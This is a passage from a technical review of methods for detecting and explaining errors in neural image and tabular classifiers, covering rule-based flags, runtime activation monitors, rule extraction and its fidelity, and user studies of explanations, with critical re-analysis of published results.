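Results on photographs are less dramatic. Kricheli and colleagues used networks that give each image a fine label and a coarse one, such as "T-14" and "tank". A typical rule flags "T-14" when the coarse label is anything other than "tank". They compared their rules with those of Xi and colleagues' learning program and with a neural network trained to predict errors from the image:

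| F1 score for errors | Neural error predictor | Earlier rule learner | New rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.18% | 82.62% | 83.17% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 68.96% | 72.78% | 77.78% |
| 36 OpenImages classes | 63.65% | 46.46% | 65.83% |

The new rules did best on all three collections, but contradictions between labels can explain only a small part of this result. For the military vehicles, the fine label was wrong in 45.65% of test images, while the fine and coarse labels contradicted each other in 7.77%. Contradictions could therefore reveal at most 17% of the images with errors, and for OpenImages the limit is about 7%. Most of the detection must come from the other conditions, which were the outputs of a second network and of yes-or-no networks for single labels. These outputs also gave the rules information that the neural error predictor lacked. "Another network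 disagrees" is a much weaker explanation than "no T-14 is a truck", because it refers the reader to a second unexplained network.

Kricheli and colleagues also used the contradictions in training. They turned the learned rules into constraints and retrained the networks to respect them. The accuracy of the fine labels rose from 54.35% to 62.43% for the military vehicles, but only from 85.76% to 86.29% for ImageNet.

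### Several networks at once

Flagging can only lower recall, so *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) combines several networks in the hope that one will recover objects lost by another. Each network has its own error rules. A program then selects which networks' predictions to accept for each label, to label as many objects as possible while keeping the share of conflicting labels below a limit. On simulated aerial images in 15 mixtures of bad weather, this improved the F1 score by an average of 13.6% relative to the best single network.

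A follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses hidden activations to estimate whether a label is wrong. Six networks each find objects and sort them into four classes. For each network and class, the researchers group the activations from training into three clusters and keep the centre of each. This gives each network 12 centres, and a small classifier turns a new object's distances from them into a probability of error. The rule flags the label if this probability is high enough.

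Nobody has to write a condition such as "the error probability is above 0.7" by hand, but it doesn't give users a reason they can understand, as a handwritten condition such as "the pedestrian is on the road" would. In unfamiliar weather, on average 74% of the flags were real errors, but the rules caught only 19% of the errors.

The handwritten and learned conditions caught different mistakes, but using both hardly changed the final F1 score because together they also removed more correct labels. On unaltered images, a simple majority vote among the six networks did as well as the full method, with an average F1 of 0.64. The rules helped when the networks were under attack. When Leiva and colleagues forced three networks to agree on the same wrong label for 90% of the objects, the F1 score was 0.42 with their method and 0.35 with the best form of voting. All these scores are probably higher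 than they would be in real use, because the researchers first removed every detection that matched no real object, which required knowing the right answers.

### Has the network been in this state before?

Another kind of alarm detects unfamiliar activity without using the meaning of the labels. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training images through the trained network. For each image it classifies correctly, they record which units in a late layer are on and which are off, building a collection of known patterns for each class. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor checks whether its pattern is in the collection for the predicted class and warns if it isn't.

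An exact match is too strict, so the monitor can allow a few differences. If the pattern 1010 is in the collection and the tolerance is one unit, 1011 also passes, but 0101 doesn't. The choice of tolerance matters a lot. The counts below are for a network that reads handwritten digits. They were calculated from the printed percentages and the 10,000 images in the standard test set, of which the network misread 119.

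| Units allowed to differ | Warnings | Warnings that were errors | Errors without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

At the strictest setting, the label was correct in about nine out of ten warnings. At the loosest, nearly a third of the warnings flagged real errors, but the monitor missed 100 of the 119 errors. Cheng and colleagues also report that, for stop signs, 54.54% of warnings flagged real errors when three units could differ. Their percentages are consistent with a test of only 240 images, in which 54.54% would be 6 of 11 warnings.

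Cheng and colleagues stress that every warning is genuine in the sense that the pattern really is outside the collection. But the network may still have chosen the right label. A worse problem is that the network can misclassify an input whose pattern is already in the collection, which triggers no warning. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a survey of such monitors, lists these familiar but misclassified inputs among the open problems, along with the choice of layer.

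Binarisation also hides unusually large activations, such as a unit reaching 80 when it never exceeded 9 in training. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes an alternative that stores each unit's lowest and highest value from training. Checking new values against that range would catch the 80, but it would miss a new combination of ordinary values, such as a bed unit and a crosswalk unit that had never been active together.

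Neither monitor labels its units, so the user learns only that something is unusual. Concept labels, if correct, could turn the second case into a readable warning, such as "bed and crosswalk have not occurred together before."

### Testing an output against common sense

Leilani Gilpin and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with their reasonableness monitors, introduced in 2018. These work from an output in words, without using the network's activations. Suppose a car's vision system reports a mailbox crossing the street. The monitor splits the report into a thing, an action and a place, and looks up each in a database of everyday facts. Crossing a street is a kind of movement, and anything that moves must either move itself or be moved by something else. A mailbox can't move itself, and the report mentions nothing that could be moving it. The monitor therefore labels the report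 unreasonable and prints these steps as its explanation.

This warning is the most informative one described here because a person can dispute each step. For example, a mailbox on the back of a lorry does cross the street, so a user who sees the lorry can dismiss the warning. But the monitor can catch only implausible errors. If the vision system mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, the report is plausible but wrong. A single scene label is also hard for the monitor to check, because "bedroom" is not implausible on its own. The monitor would need a second statement to compare it with, such as a concept label for a bathtub or a crosswalk.

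### Is any of this better than a confidence score?

Most classifiers already provide a simple measure of confidence. They turn their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest probability indicates how confident the classifier is in its label. Users can accept the label when this probability is above, say, 0.9 and check it otherwise. This method needs no rules or extra computation, and it also ranks outputs from most to least doubtful.

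Modern networks are often overconfident, but this matters less when confidence is used to decide which labels to check. A network that gives a confidence of 0.99 when it should give 0.90, and 0.90 when it should give 0.70, still ranks its outputs correctly. The damaging errors are wrong labels with higher confidence than many correct ones, and another source of evidence could help with these.

*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) trains a second neural network to predict, from the image alone, whether the first network will classify it correctly. This error predictor learns from images held back from the first network, and it doesn't give a reason for its predictions. To test it, Totakura and Chakraborty kept the images it rated most likely to be classified correctly and measured the first network's accuracy on those. They deliberately used weak classifiers. The one for CIFAR-10, a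 collection of small photographs in ten classes, was right for only 64.08% of the test images.

| Share of images kept | Confidence | MetaErr | Average of both | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90.87% | 91.51% | 92.54% | 91.54% |
| 80% | 78.76% | 80.07% | 81.10% | 80.10% |
| 90% | 70.19% | 71.17% | 72.19% | 71.20% |

Totakura and Chakraborty conclude that MetaErr beats confidence and that averaging the two is better still. The last column, which is not in their paper, casts doubt on this. The network labels only 64.08% of the images correctly, so if 80% of them are kept, accuracy on those can't exceed 64.08/0.80, or 80.10%, even with a perfect ranking. MetaErr's results match this ceiling almost exactly, which would mean it predicted nearly every mistake. The averaged results exceed the ceiling, which is impossible if the overall accuracy is right. The same pattern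 appears in their results for two other collections. There must be an error in the evaluation or the tables, so the advantage of one or two points over confidence alone isn't good evidence for their conclusion.

Research on the rule systems has not settled this question either. Xi and colleagues report no comparison with confidence, and Kricheli and colleagues compare their rules with a neural error predictor. A fair test would take labels with, say, at least 90% confidence and compare the error rates of those that a rule flags and those it doesn't. If the flagged labels are wrong more often, the rule adds information about errors that the confidence score lacks. This is quite possible for the Toyota rule, because a network can be very confident about two contradictory labels.

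Until someone runs that test, the best argument for rules and reasonableness monitors is that they give a reason for doubting a classification. A reason such as "Toyota, but US-made" can help a user decide what to check, whereas a confidence of 0.62 only signals that the classification needs another look.

### The right label for the wrong reason

These warning signs are of little use when the network reaches the correct label for a bad reason. The outputs agree, the activation pattern is familiar from training, and the network's confidence is probably high, so detecting the problem requires examining the reason itself.

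Researchers call such cases "Clever Hans" predictions, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' small, unintended movements. Lapuschkin and colleagues described an example in 2019. An image classifier of an older, non-neural design recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs, but heat maps showed that it often relied on a line of text in the corner, because about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the same photographer's tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse after the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it. Ordinary testing had missed the problem because the test photographs carried the same tags as the training photographs.

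Heat maps worked here because the tag was in one part of the image. A fault that affects the whole image is harder to see on a map, but a rule with named kernels might reveal it. In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) applied ERIC, which learns rules from binarised kernels, to networks that make diagnoses from chest X-rays. One set detected COVID-19 and another detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

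To name a kernel, Ngan and colleagues averaged its feature maps over the ten training images that activated it most. Chest X-rays all have the same layout, so the average shows which part of the body the kernel usually responds to. They then looked for differences in that part between the X-rays that activated the kernel most and least. A program sorted the averaged maps into groups, four of which matched regions of the chest. About two-thirds of the maps for pleural effusion matched no clear region and went into a group called "redundant".

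The COVID-19 rules had an average accuracy of 98.6%, the same as the networks', and a fidelity of 99.7%. One rule classified an image as COVID-19 if two kernels indicated haziness in the lungs and a third, called MC, was below its threshold. MC came from the redundant group and seemed to respond to how grey the whole image was. Ngan and colleagues point out that there is no medical justification for treating greyness as a sign of COVID-19.

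Greyness could help to separate the classes because the COVID-19 X-rays came from one collection and the healthy ones from another, and the two sources may have produced their images differently. Ngan and colleagues knew of this risk and expected the rules to expose it. The rule did give good reason to suspect the problem, which the accuracy of 98.6% alone would not have done.

It doesn't prove that the networks depended on greyness. Setting every kernel in the redundant group to zero barely changed the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. This offers little reassurance, because setting random groups of 60 to 70% of the kernels to zero didn't reduce accuracy much either, so the networks had plenty of spare information. A difference between the two collections could also affect the kernels labelled as lung regions, which removing MC would leave untouched. The best test would use healthy and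 COVID-19 X-rays from the same hospitals and machines. If accuracy fell sharply, the networks had probably learned to recognise the source of the image.

A person also had to recognise that greyness was a bad reason for the classification, because ERIC handles MC like any other kernel and nothing in the rule marks it as suspicious. A symbolic layer could recognise bad reasons automatically only if its background knowledge listed the acceptable signs of each disease, and it would then reject any real sign missing from the list.

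### When the rules are wrong

Even the Toyota rule can fail. Toyota has factories in the United States, so the rule holds only if "US-made" refers to the brand's nationality. Suppose the network learned that definition, but a new collection uses the place of manufacture and contains many Toyotas from American factories. The rule again flags 15 of 100 labels, but now only 3 of them are wrong. Of the remaining 85 labels, 68 are correct, so precision stays at 80% and the user loses 12 correct labels without improving it. If fewer than 3 of the flagged labels were wrong, the rule would lower precision.

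Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "distribution invariant" if its flags never lower precision across a given set of circumstances. They suggest contradictions as good candidates, because two labels that exclude each other can't both be right under any circumstances. But a contradiction doesn't show which label is wrong. For the 3 real Toyotas in the original example, the wrong label was presumably "US-made", but the rule withdrew "Toyota". The correction rule would then have relabeled each car "Dodge", which is false but no longer contradicts any other label.

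Incomplete rules leave some errors unflagged. In the original example, they missed 8 of the 20 wrong labels, perhaps because the network had called a Honda a Toyota and correctly given its country as Japan. Users who take the absence of a warning as approval may check unflagged labels less carefully than they would have without any rules. Kricheli and colleagues tested one kind of incompleteness by removing some of the fine classes from training and giving their images labels from the remaining classes. Error detection and the recovery of constraints got gradually worse as they removed more classes.

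Rules learned from the network's own training data have a further weakness, because a well-trained network makes few mistakes on that data. Cheng and colleagues' traffic-sign network correctly classified 99.98% of its training images and 96.73% of new ones. A program learning rules from the training data would have only about 2 mistakes per 10,000 images to learn from, and these might not resemble the 327 that the network makes per 10,000 new images. Learning the rules from held-back images, as MetaErr does for its predictions, provides more mistakes, but those labelled images can't then be used to train the network.

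## Does the justification report what the network computed?

On desert roads, driveways and forest roads, ERIC's rules were 81.6% accurate and the network they imitate was 90.2% accurate. Out of 1,000 photographs, the network therefore mislabels 98 and the rules mislabel 184. If no photograph fools both, they disagree on 98 + 184 = 282 photographs and agree on the other 718. If all 98 of the network's mistakes fool the rules too, and both give the same wrong label each time, they disagree on only 184 − 98 = 86 and agree on 914. For any two accuracies $a$ and $b$, the fidelity $F$ lies in the range

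$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

Measuring fidelity directly replaces this range with one figure, but that figure doesn't show which outputs the rules reproduce. Suppose fidelity were 81.6%. The rules might match the network on 816 photographs it classifies correctly and reproduce none of its 98 mistakes. Or they might match it on 767 correct classifications and reproduce 49 of its mistakes. Both sets of rules would have the same fidelity, although only the second would explain any of the network's mistakes.

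Even a fidelity of 100% wouldn't show how the network works. Two programs could take the roll of two dice and output whether the total is even, but do it differently. One adds the dice and checks the total, while the other checks whether the dice are both even or both odd, without computing a total. They agree on all 36 rolls. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this match in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. By that standard, either dice program would be a poor explanation of the other.

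The rule "bedroom if bed and pillow and not sink" has only one intermediate step, the three true-or-false values. Comparing that step with the activations proves little, because the values came from the activations. A test needs to check whether the network uses those values.

### Changing a unit to test the reason

The way to find out is to alter a named kernel, run the rest of the network again and compare the new label with the one that the rule implies. Take the bedroom photograph from the start, where the bed kernel had a strength of 8.2 against a threshold of 5.0 and the sink kernel had 0.4 against 2.0. Suppose that the network really relies on a curtain kernel alone:

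| Change | Label implied by the rule | Label from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Set bed to 0 | not bedroom | bedroom |
| Lower bed from 8.2 to 5.5 | bedroom | bedroom |
| Raise sink from 0.4 to 3.0 | not bedroom | bedroom |
| Set curtain to 0 | bedroom | not bedroom |

If beds and curtains always appear together, the rule and the network agree on every ordinary photograph. Three of the four changes separate them. The change from 8.2 to 5.5 tests the threshold. If it altered the label, the network would be using the degree of activation, which binarisation removed.

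In a real system, the implied label has to come from the whole rule set, because another rule may still lead to "bedroom" when the bed kernel is off. The earlier warnings about switching units off also apply. If a prediction fails, the rule, the threshold or the choice of kernel could be wrong, and the test doesn't show which. Still, it checks a specific claim about the network, whereas randomising the weights, as researchers did with heat maps, shows only that an explanation depends on training.

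Studies of rule explanations seldom go this far. Stan and colleagues say extracted rules are evaluated on fidelity, coverage, size and comprehensibility, and they list measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem. The nearest experiments described so far don't test a rule's predictions. Wojciechowski and colleagues had readers switch off units that the text mentioned, but their texts contain no rules.

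Ngan and colleagues did have rules, and they set a large group of kernels to zero, including MC, the kernel that seemed to respond to greyness. But their COVID-19 rule requires MC to be below its threshold, and zero is below it. An X-ray that already satisfied the rule still satisfied it after the change, so the rule implied no change of label. Raising MC above its threshold would have tested the rule.

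### Looking for a rule behind every unit

To match the network layer by layer, an explanation would need a good rule for each unit along the way. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested whether such rules exist. They revived the M-of-N rules of Towell and Shavlik and searched for the best one for each unit, in terms of the units that feed into it:

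1. Choose a threshold for the target unit. The program picks the value that gives the most information about the network's label.
2. Choose a threshold for each input, this time to give the most information about whether the target unit is on. If the input has a negative weight, the condition is that the input is off.
3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights.
4. For every N, take the first N conditions and try every M from 1 to N.

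Sorting the inputs by weight makes the search feasible. A unit with 25 inputs has about 419 million possible M-of-N rules, but only 325 that use the largest weights first. Searching only those rules finds the best one if the inputs can take every combination of values, but may miss it if the inputs are correlated. In convolutional layers, the program explains each kernel only at the position that gives the most information about the label.

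Each rule $R$ receives a loss that combines its error with its complexity:

$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R), \qquad C(R) = \frac{\log\big(M\binom{N}{M}\big)}{\log(\text{largest possible value})}.$$

$E(R)$ is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. $M\binom{N}{M}$ is the number of conditions in the rule when written out in plain "if A and B" form. A 3-of-4 rule becomes four rules of three conditions each, or 12 conditions in all. The setting $\beta$ determines how much accuracy the search gives up for a shorter rule.

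Odense and d'Avila Garcez print three rules for one unit in the first layer of a network that sorts pictures of clothing. The unit covers a 5 by 5 patch, so it has 25 inputs. The complexities and losses below come from applying their formulas to those rules, with the lowest loss in each column in bold:

| Rule | Error | Complexity | Loss, β = 0 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
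| 5 of 13 | 0.025 | 0.49 | **0.025** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.043 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 | **0.130** |

(The paper gives the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%. These are probably fractions with a stray percentage sign, because an error printed elsewhere as 0.013% corresponds to an accuracy of 98.7% in the table of results.)

### Why the hidden layers resisted

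The main experiment used three small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and a final layer that gives each possible digit a probability. Two learned from labels throughout but used different activation functions. The third learned its first three layers without labels, as an autoencoder, before a final layer was added and trained on top.

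In the two networks that learned from labels throughout, only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate. The layer of 128 units was the worst. Rules for hidden units in one of these networks were wrong 6.6% of the time at a complexity of 0.18, and 8.4% of the time at 0.048. If an argument needed ten rules with the 6.6% error rate and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about half the time. Odense and d'Avila Garcez kept errors from accumulating by feeding each rule the network's real activations instead of the output of earlier rules, so a complete chain would have a higher error rate than they reported.

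They attribute the failure to large numbers of inputs that hardly matter alone but matter a lot together. In the example from the 1990s, a unit with a threshold of 11 had three weights near 6.1 and four near 1.1, and a program could safely ignore the small ones. If 200 inputs of weight 0.1 replaced those four, together they could contribute 20, enough to turn the unit on without any of the large inputs. The unit may then have no accurate M-of-N rule of any length. A short rule that leaves out the small inputs will often be wrong, and a long rule that includes them fails too, because an M-of-N rule counts every condition equally and so treats a weight of 0.1 like one of 6.1.

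Some of the mismatch between the rules and the network may come from the method used to search for rules. On the first layer of a small network that rates cars, Odense and d'Avila Garcez's rules matched the units 90.3% of the time. CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal rules, reached 93.4% at a similar complexity. But CORELS ran out of memory on a promoter network with only 25 hidden units, so we can't use it to find out how much better the rules for a deep network could be.

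### Why the final layer gave way

| Network's task | Accuracy, no penalty on length | Complexity | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.70 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the network's own final layer. For the digits, a small penalty on length lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and cut the complexity from 0.70 to 0.06, about the complexity of a 3-of-9 rule. Odense and d'Avila Garcez report that some rules used as few as 3 of the 128 units, and that compact rules were often more than 99% accurate. They infer that the final layer uses relatively few of its inputs to assign each label.

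These percentages are less impressive than they look. Each rule is for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the network's label is "7". With ten digits, a rule that always gave "no" would be right about 90% of the time. The extracted rules do much better, with an error of 1.3%. But a label depends on all ten rules, so up to 13% of the images would have at least one wrong rule if the errors fell on different images.

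The autoencoder network's final layer had no accurate rules of any complexity, although the paper's abstract lists it among the successes. The conditions in the successful rules also refer to units that have no names. A rule such as "The label is 7 if at least two of units 12, 40 and 95 are on" explains the label using units in the previous layer, which still need explaining, and that layer was the one that was hard to describe with rules.

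Rules that match a network on ordinary images can disagree with it much more often on unusual ones. In a preliminary experiment, Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial images, which have small changes designed to make a network fail. The digit network classified none of them correctly, but the most complex M-of-N rules classified 376 correctly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez see this as a possible way to make classifiers more robust. But the rules failed to explain the network's classifications on at least those 376 images, because they gave different answers from the network. On ordinary images, they had matched the final layer 99.6% of the time.

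Later work has mostly avoided this obstacle. Elite training and the sparse concept layer for vision transformers change the network until short rules fit it. *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (Wagner, 2022), a thesis that Garcez supervised, tests concept probes and extracted decision trees, finds limits in both, and turns to Logic Tensor Networks. These use the network to compute a logical statement's degree of truth, from 0 to 1. A user could check how true "every bedroom contains a bed" is for the network and, if the result is unwelcome, add a constraint and continue training. Wagner used such constraints to make classifiers fairer.

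Another response is that single units were the wrong things to explain. Many are polysemantic, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the meaningful variables in a network are generally not its neurons, so researchers have to discover those variables. They acknowledge that the whole enterprise depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave open whether the limits they found come from their method or from the networks.

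### Should anyone explain a black box?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models don't reliably report what the models compute, so people making high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should use models whose own calculation serves as the explanation. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and if it is wrong for one in ten, a user who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust it or the model. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs have clear meanings, such as a person's age. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

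The dice programs show that an explanation could match every output and still describe the wrong process, so the problem is worse than this argument requires. Her remedy also applies to NeSyFOLD, whose proofs are exact if the rules replace the end of the network.

How accurate interpretable designs are depends on the data. In *Neural Reasoning Networks*, Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2024) compared eleven classifiers on 22 tabular datasets. An interpretable design, the neural additive model, had the best average score, 2.8% above that of a random forest, a strong method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results, so each input's contribution is an exact number that can be plotted. Stan and colleagues find more mixed results across the field, with some interpretable designs still losing a few points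 of accuracy on real-world data.

Rudin's approach is harder to apply to photographs, because a simple formula over pixels isn't interpretable. Some networks therefore compare parts of an image with stored examples, so a user can see which earlier bird's wing the new one resembles. But the network still computes the resemblance in layers that nobody can interpret.

Replacing the model also doesn't help someone whom an existing network has already refused a loan, because a new model can't supply the reason for a past decision. Stan and colleagues recommend extracting rules in such cases, when an organisation needs reasons but can't change the network it is using. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same testing as any explanation produced afterwards.

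### Building the logic in

Carrow and colleagues' own design makes every unit an "and" or an "or". An "and" unit computes

$$\text{clip}\Big(1 - \sum_j |w_j|\,(1 - x_j)\Big),$$

where each input $x_j$ is a degree of truth and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. An "or" unit adds up $|w_j|\,x_j$ instead. A negative weight means "not", so the unit uses $1 - x_j$ in place of $x_j$. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and inputs of 0.9 and 0.6, the "and" unit gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

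During training, the program also changes which inputs each unit receives. Whenever progress stalls, it removes conditions with small weights and tries new ones, favouring inputs that have helped before.

To explain an output, another program starts at the final unit and works backwards. At each unit, it computes how true each input had to be for the unit to reach its value, and keeps only the inputs that were true enough. It then simplifies what is left, for example by shortening "income above 2 and income above 3" to "income above 3" and dropping the false branches of an "or". The result is one list of conditions that are all true for the case in question.

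These conditions come from the network's own structure, so they give a much more direct account than a surrogate can. But the words "and" and "or" leave out the weights. If the first input in the example were completely true and the second completely false, the "and" unit would still give 0.5, even though the statement in English would be false.

Readability also reduces accuracy. The neural additive model did better than Carrow and colleagues' classifier on 20 of the 22 datasets and tied on the other two. They describe their classifier as statistically similar to the best methods, including the additive model, but their statistical test compares the two sets of scores as a whole and ignores which scores come from the same dataset. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all 20 comparisons that weren't ties only about once in 500,000 times. Their design uses far fewer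 parameters, about 1,000 compared with 861,000. It also trains 43% faster than the average of two other interpretable designs, but the tree-based methods are 3 to 11 times faster still.

The explanations contain 14.8 conditions on average. One printed example, about house prices in a Californian district, has eight conditions, which together cover every input variable in the dataset. They include a latitude of at most 33.94 and a median income between 2.192 and 2.879. As with MYCIN's rules, a reader learns which conditions applied but not why they should matter.

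Carrow and colleagues disturbed inputs, rather than units, one at a time. They measured how much the classifier's performance changed and compared this with the importance each method gave to the input. The rank correlation was 0.80 for their design and 0.74 for the additive model. They treat this correlation as a measure of correctness, but the additive model scored only 0.74 even though its contributions are exact. The test must therefore measure something besides faithfulness, perhaps because several inputs carry the same information, so the small difference in scores is weak evidence that their design is more faithful.

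AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an article by one of the method's designers, describes a smaller component called the Transparent Explainable Logic Layer. It is an ordinary weighted sum with two restrictions: the inputs must be 0 or 1, and the weights must be positive. In the article's example, the layer computes

$$y = \sigma(5x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.5),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and a positive total counts as "true". The first input is enough alone, since 5 exceeds 2.5. The second and third are enough together, since 4 does too, but neither is enough without the other. The rule is therefore "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$", and it matches the layer for every possible input.

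This is close to the search that SUBSET carried out in the 1990s. Positive weights make the search easier, because turning on another input can never make a true output false. But the list of rules can still be long. The earlier unit with 20 equal inputs would still need 184,756 rules. Positive weights also can't express "not", so "no sink" would need an input of its own.

Another difficulty is that when such layers are stacked, their combined rules can give a different answer from the network. When only $x_3$ is on, the total is −0.5 and the rule gives "false", but the layer outputs 0.38, not 0. If a second layer multiplies this unrounded value by 5 and subtracts 1.5, its total is 0.4, which counts as "true", although the two layers' rules together would give "false".

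Both designs need inputs that already have names, as MACIE did in the 1980s. Carrow and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether their design would work for images or language. A logic layer could be added to an ordinary image network, and its rules would exactly describe the computation from the named units onwards, but the path from the pixels to those units would be as hard to explain as before.

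### From extraction to built-in designs

The field as a whole has moved in this direction. Stan and colleagues sorted 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, by when the symbols enter. Their yearly counts add up as follows:

| Period | Rules extracted after training | Knowledge added during training | Symbolic reasoning built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 7 (27%) | 11 (42%) | 8 (31%) |
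| 2020–2022 | 37 (37%) | 18 (18%) | 46 (46%) |
| 2023–June 2025 | 35 (24%) | 42 (29%) | 69 (47%) |

Stan and colleagues conclude that extraction has levelled off while the other two approaches have accelerated. But the last period is half a year shorter, so the number of extraction studies per year rose slightly, from about 12 to 14, though the other two approaches grew faster.

The counts also don't cover the whole literature, because Stan and colleagues searched only leading journals and conferences, and a program then chose a varied sample of papers for close reading. Some systems fit more than one column. For example, the review lists a 2024 system by Padalkar and colleagues under extraction in one part and among the hybrid designs in another.

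Building knowledge into a network doesn't guarantee that the network follows it. Many of the methods in the middle column add a penalty for breaking a rule, but Stan and colleagues warn that this makes violations rarer without preventing them. Extracted rules can become less faithful to the network as the data or the network changes, so someone has to measure their fidelity again.

Evaluation has not kept pace with the new designs. Stan and colleagues found that studies measure such different things that their results are hard to compare, and that few studies involve human participants. They recommend that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy, and state which outputs each explanation covers and whether it describes the network exactly or approximately.

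## Do verbal justifications help people judge a network's output?

An explanation such as "This is a bedroom because there is a bed and a pillow and no sink" may please readers, help them predict how the network will label the next photograph, or help them decide whether this label is right. Studies often mix these outcomes, although an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. Stan and colleagues found that few studies of symbolic explanations involve human participants, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with heat maps, highlighted words, or sentences from other kinds of system.

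In the explainable AI programme it launched in May 2017, DARPA, the American defence research agency, planned to measure several outcomes separately, including users' satisfaction, their ability to predict what the system will do, their performance on the task, and whether they trust the system when they should. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the example of an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to report, when the system often raises false alarms.

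Eleven teams built systems for the programme. A team led from Berkeley drew on Park and colleagues' model, which points to its evidence while writing. The plan was to test each system with explanations, without them and with only some of them, and to compare it with a standard system that offers none. This last comparison matters because a network redesigned to be explainable may perform worse at its main task. Gunning and Aha's article covers the work before the first formal evaluations in autumn 2018, so it describes their design but not their results.

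### Whether people like them

In the preference experiment with lists of concepts, participants chose human lists over Concept Induction's 83% of the time, but the experiment measured only which lists they liked better. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) gives the votes for all 45 pairs of scenes, and they vary a lot around the averages. GPT-4's lists beat the human ones on 8 pairs, including a 63 to 21 win for the pair of bakeries and apartment buildings. But they lost to Concept Induction's lists on 12 pairs, including a 79 to 11 loss for the pair of hotel rooms and cockpits.

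The experiment repeated the design of *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, 2022), but replaced the semi-random lists with lists from GPT-4. In the original, people found Concept Induction's lists more meaningful than the semi-random lists, but preferred human lists to Concept Induction's 87% of the time. In the later experiment, the lists came from the objects tagged in the photographs, and the classifier was a simple statistical model that used the same tags. The votes therefore can't show whether anyone understood a neural network better.

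People say they would give up some accuracy to get explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 950 participants and asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. Participants rated their own understanding of the explanations at 3.8 on average, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. After they learned how well they had done on the task, the average fell to 3.5.

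Explanations don't always improve people's opinion of a system. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants rated the AI's accuracy slightly higher after seeing textual explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.272). Labelled highlights on an image also made no significant difference.

### Whether people can predict the network

In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining large vision models, participants studied photographs with a classifier's labels and explanations, then predicted its labels for new photographs. The new photographs came without explanations because a heat map can reveal the label.

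One group trained with maps that marked whatever stood out in the photograph and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group predicted the labels less accurately than a group that had seen no explanations. Irrelevant explanations can therefore make people's predictions worse, presumably because people learn a false account of the network and apply it.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people could use heat maps to predict a network's output. They showed participants four heat maps for one photograph, each for a different unnamed label, and asked them to pick the map for the label the network had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps for bird photographs, participants picked correctly in 69.2% of cases when the network was right and 53.6% when it was wrong.

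Their results for BagNet are more surprising. This network adds up the evidence in each label's heat map and chooses the label with the highest total, so the maps show its last step exactly. They were still of little use to participants, who only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. Participants did this in 50.4% of cases when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the maps for the leading labels looked so similar that people couldn't see the difference that decided the label.

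Long explanations cause a similar problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) tested how well 125 people could reason with explanations that used different numbers of concepts. They concluded that people can handle far fewer concepts than the hundreds or thousands some methods use, which favours a short proof for one photograph over a complete rule set.

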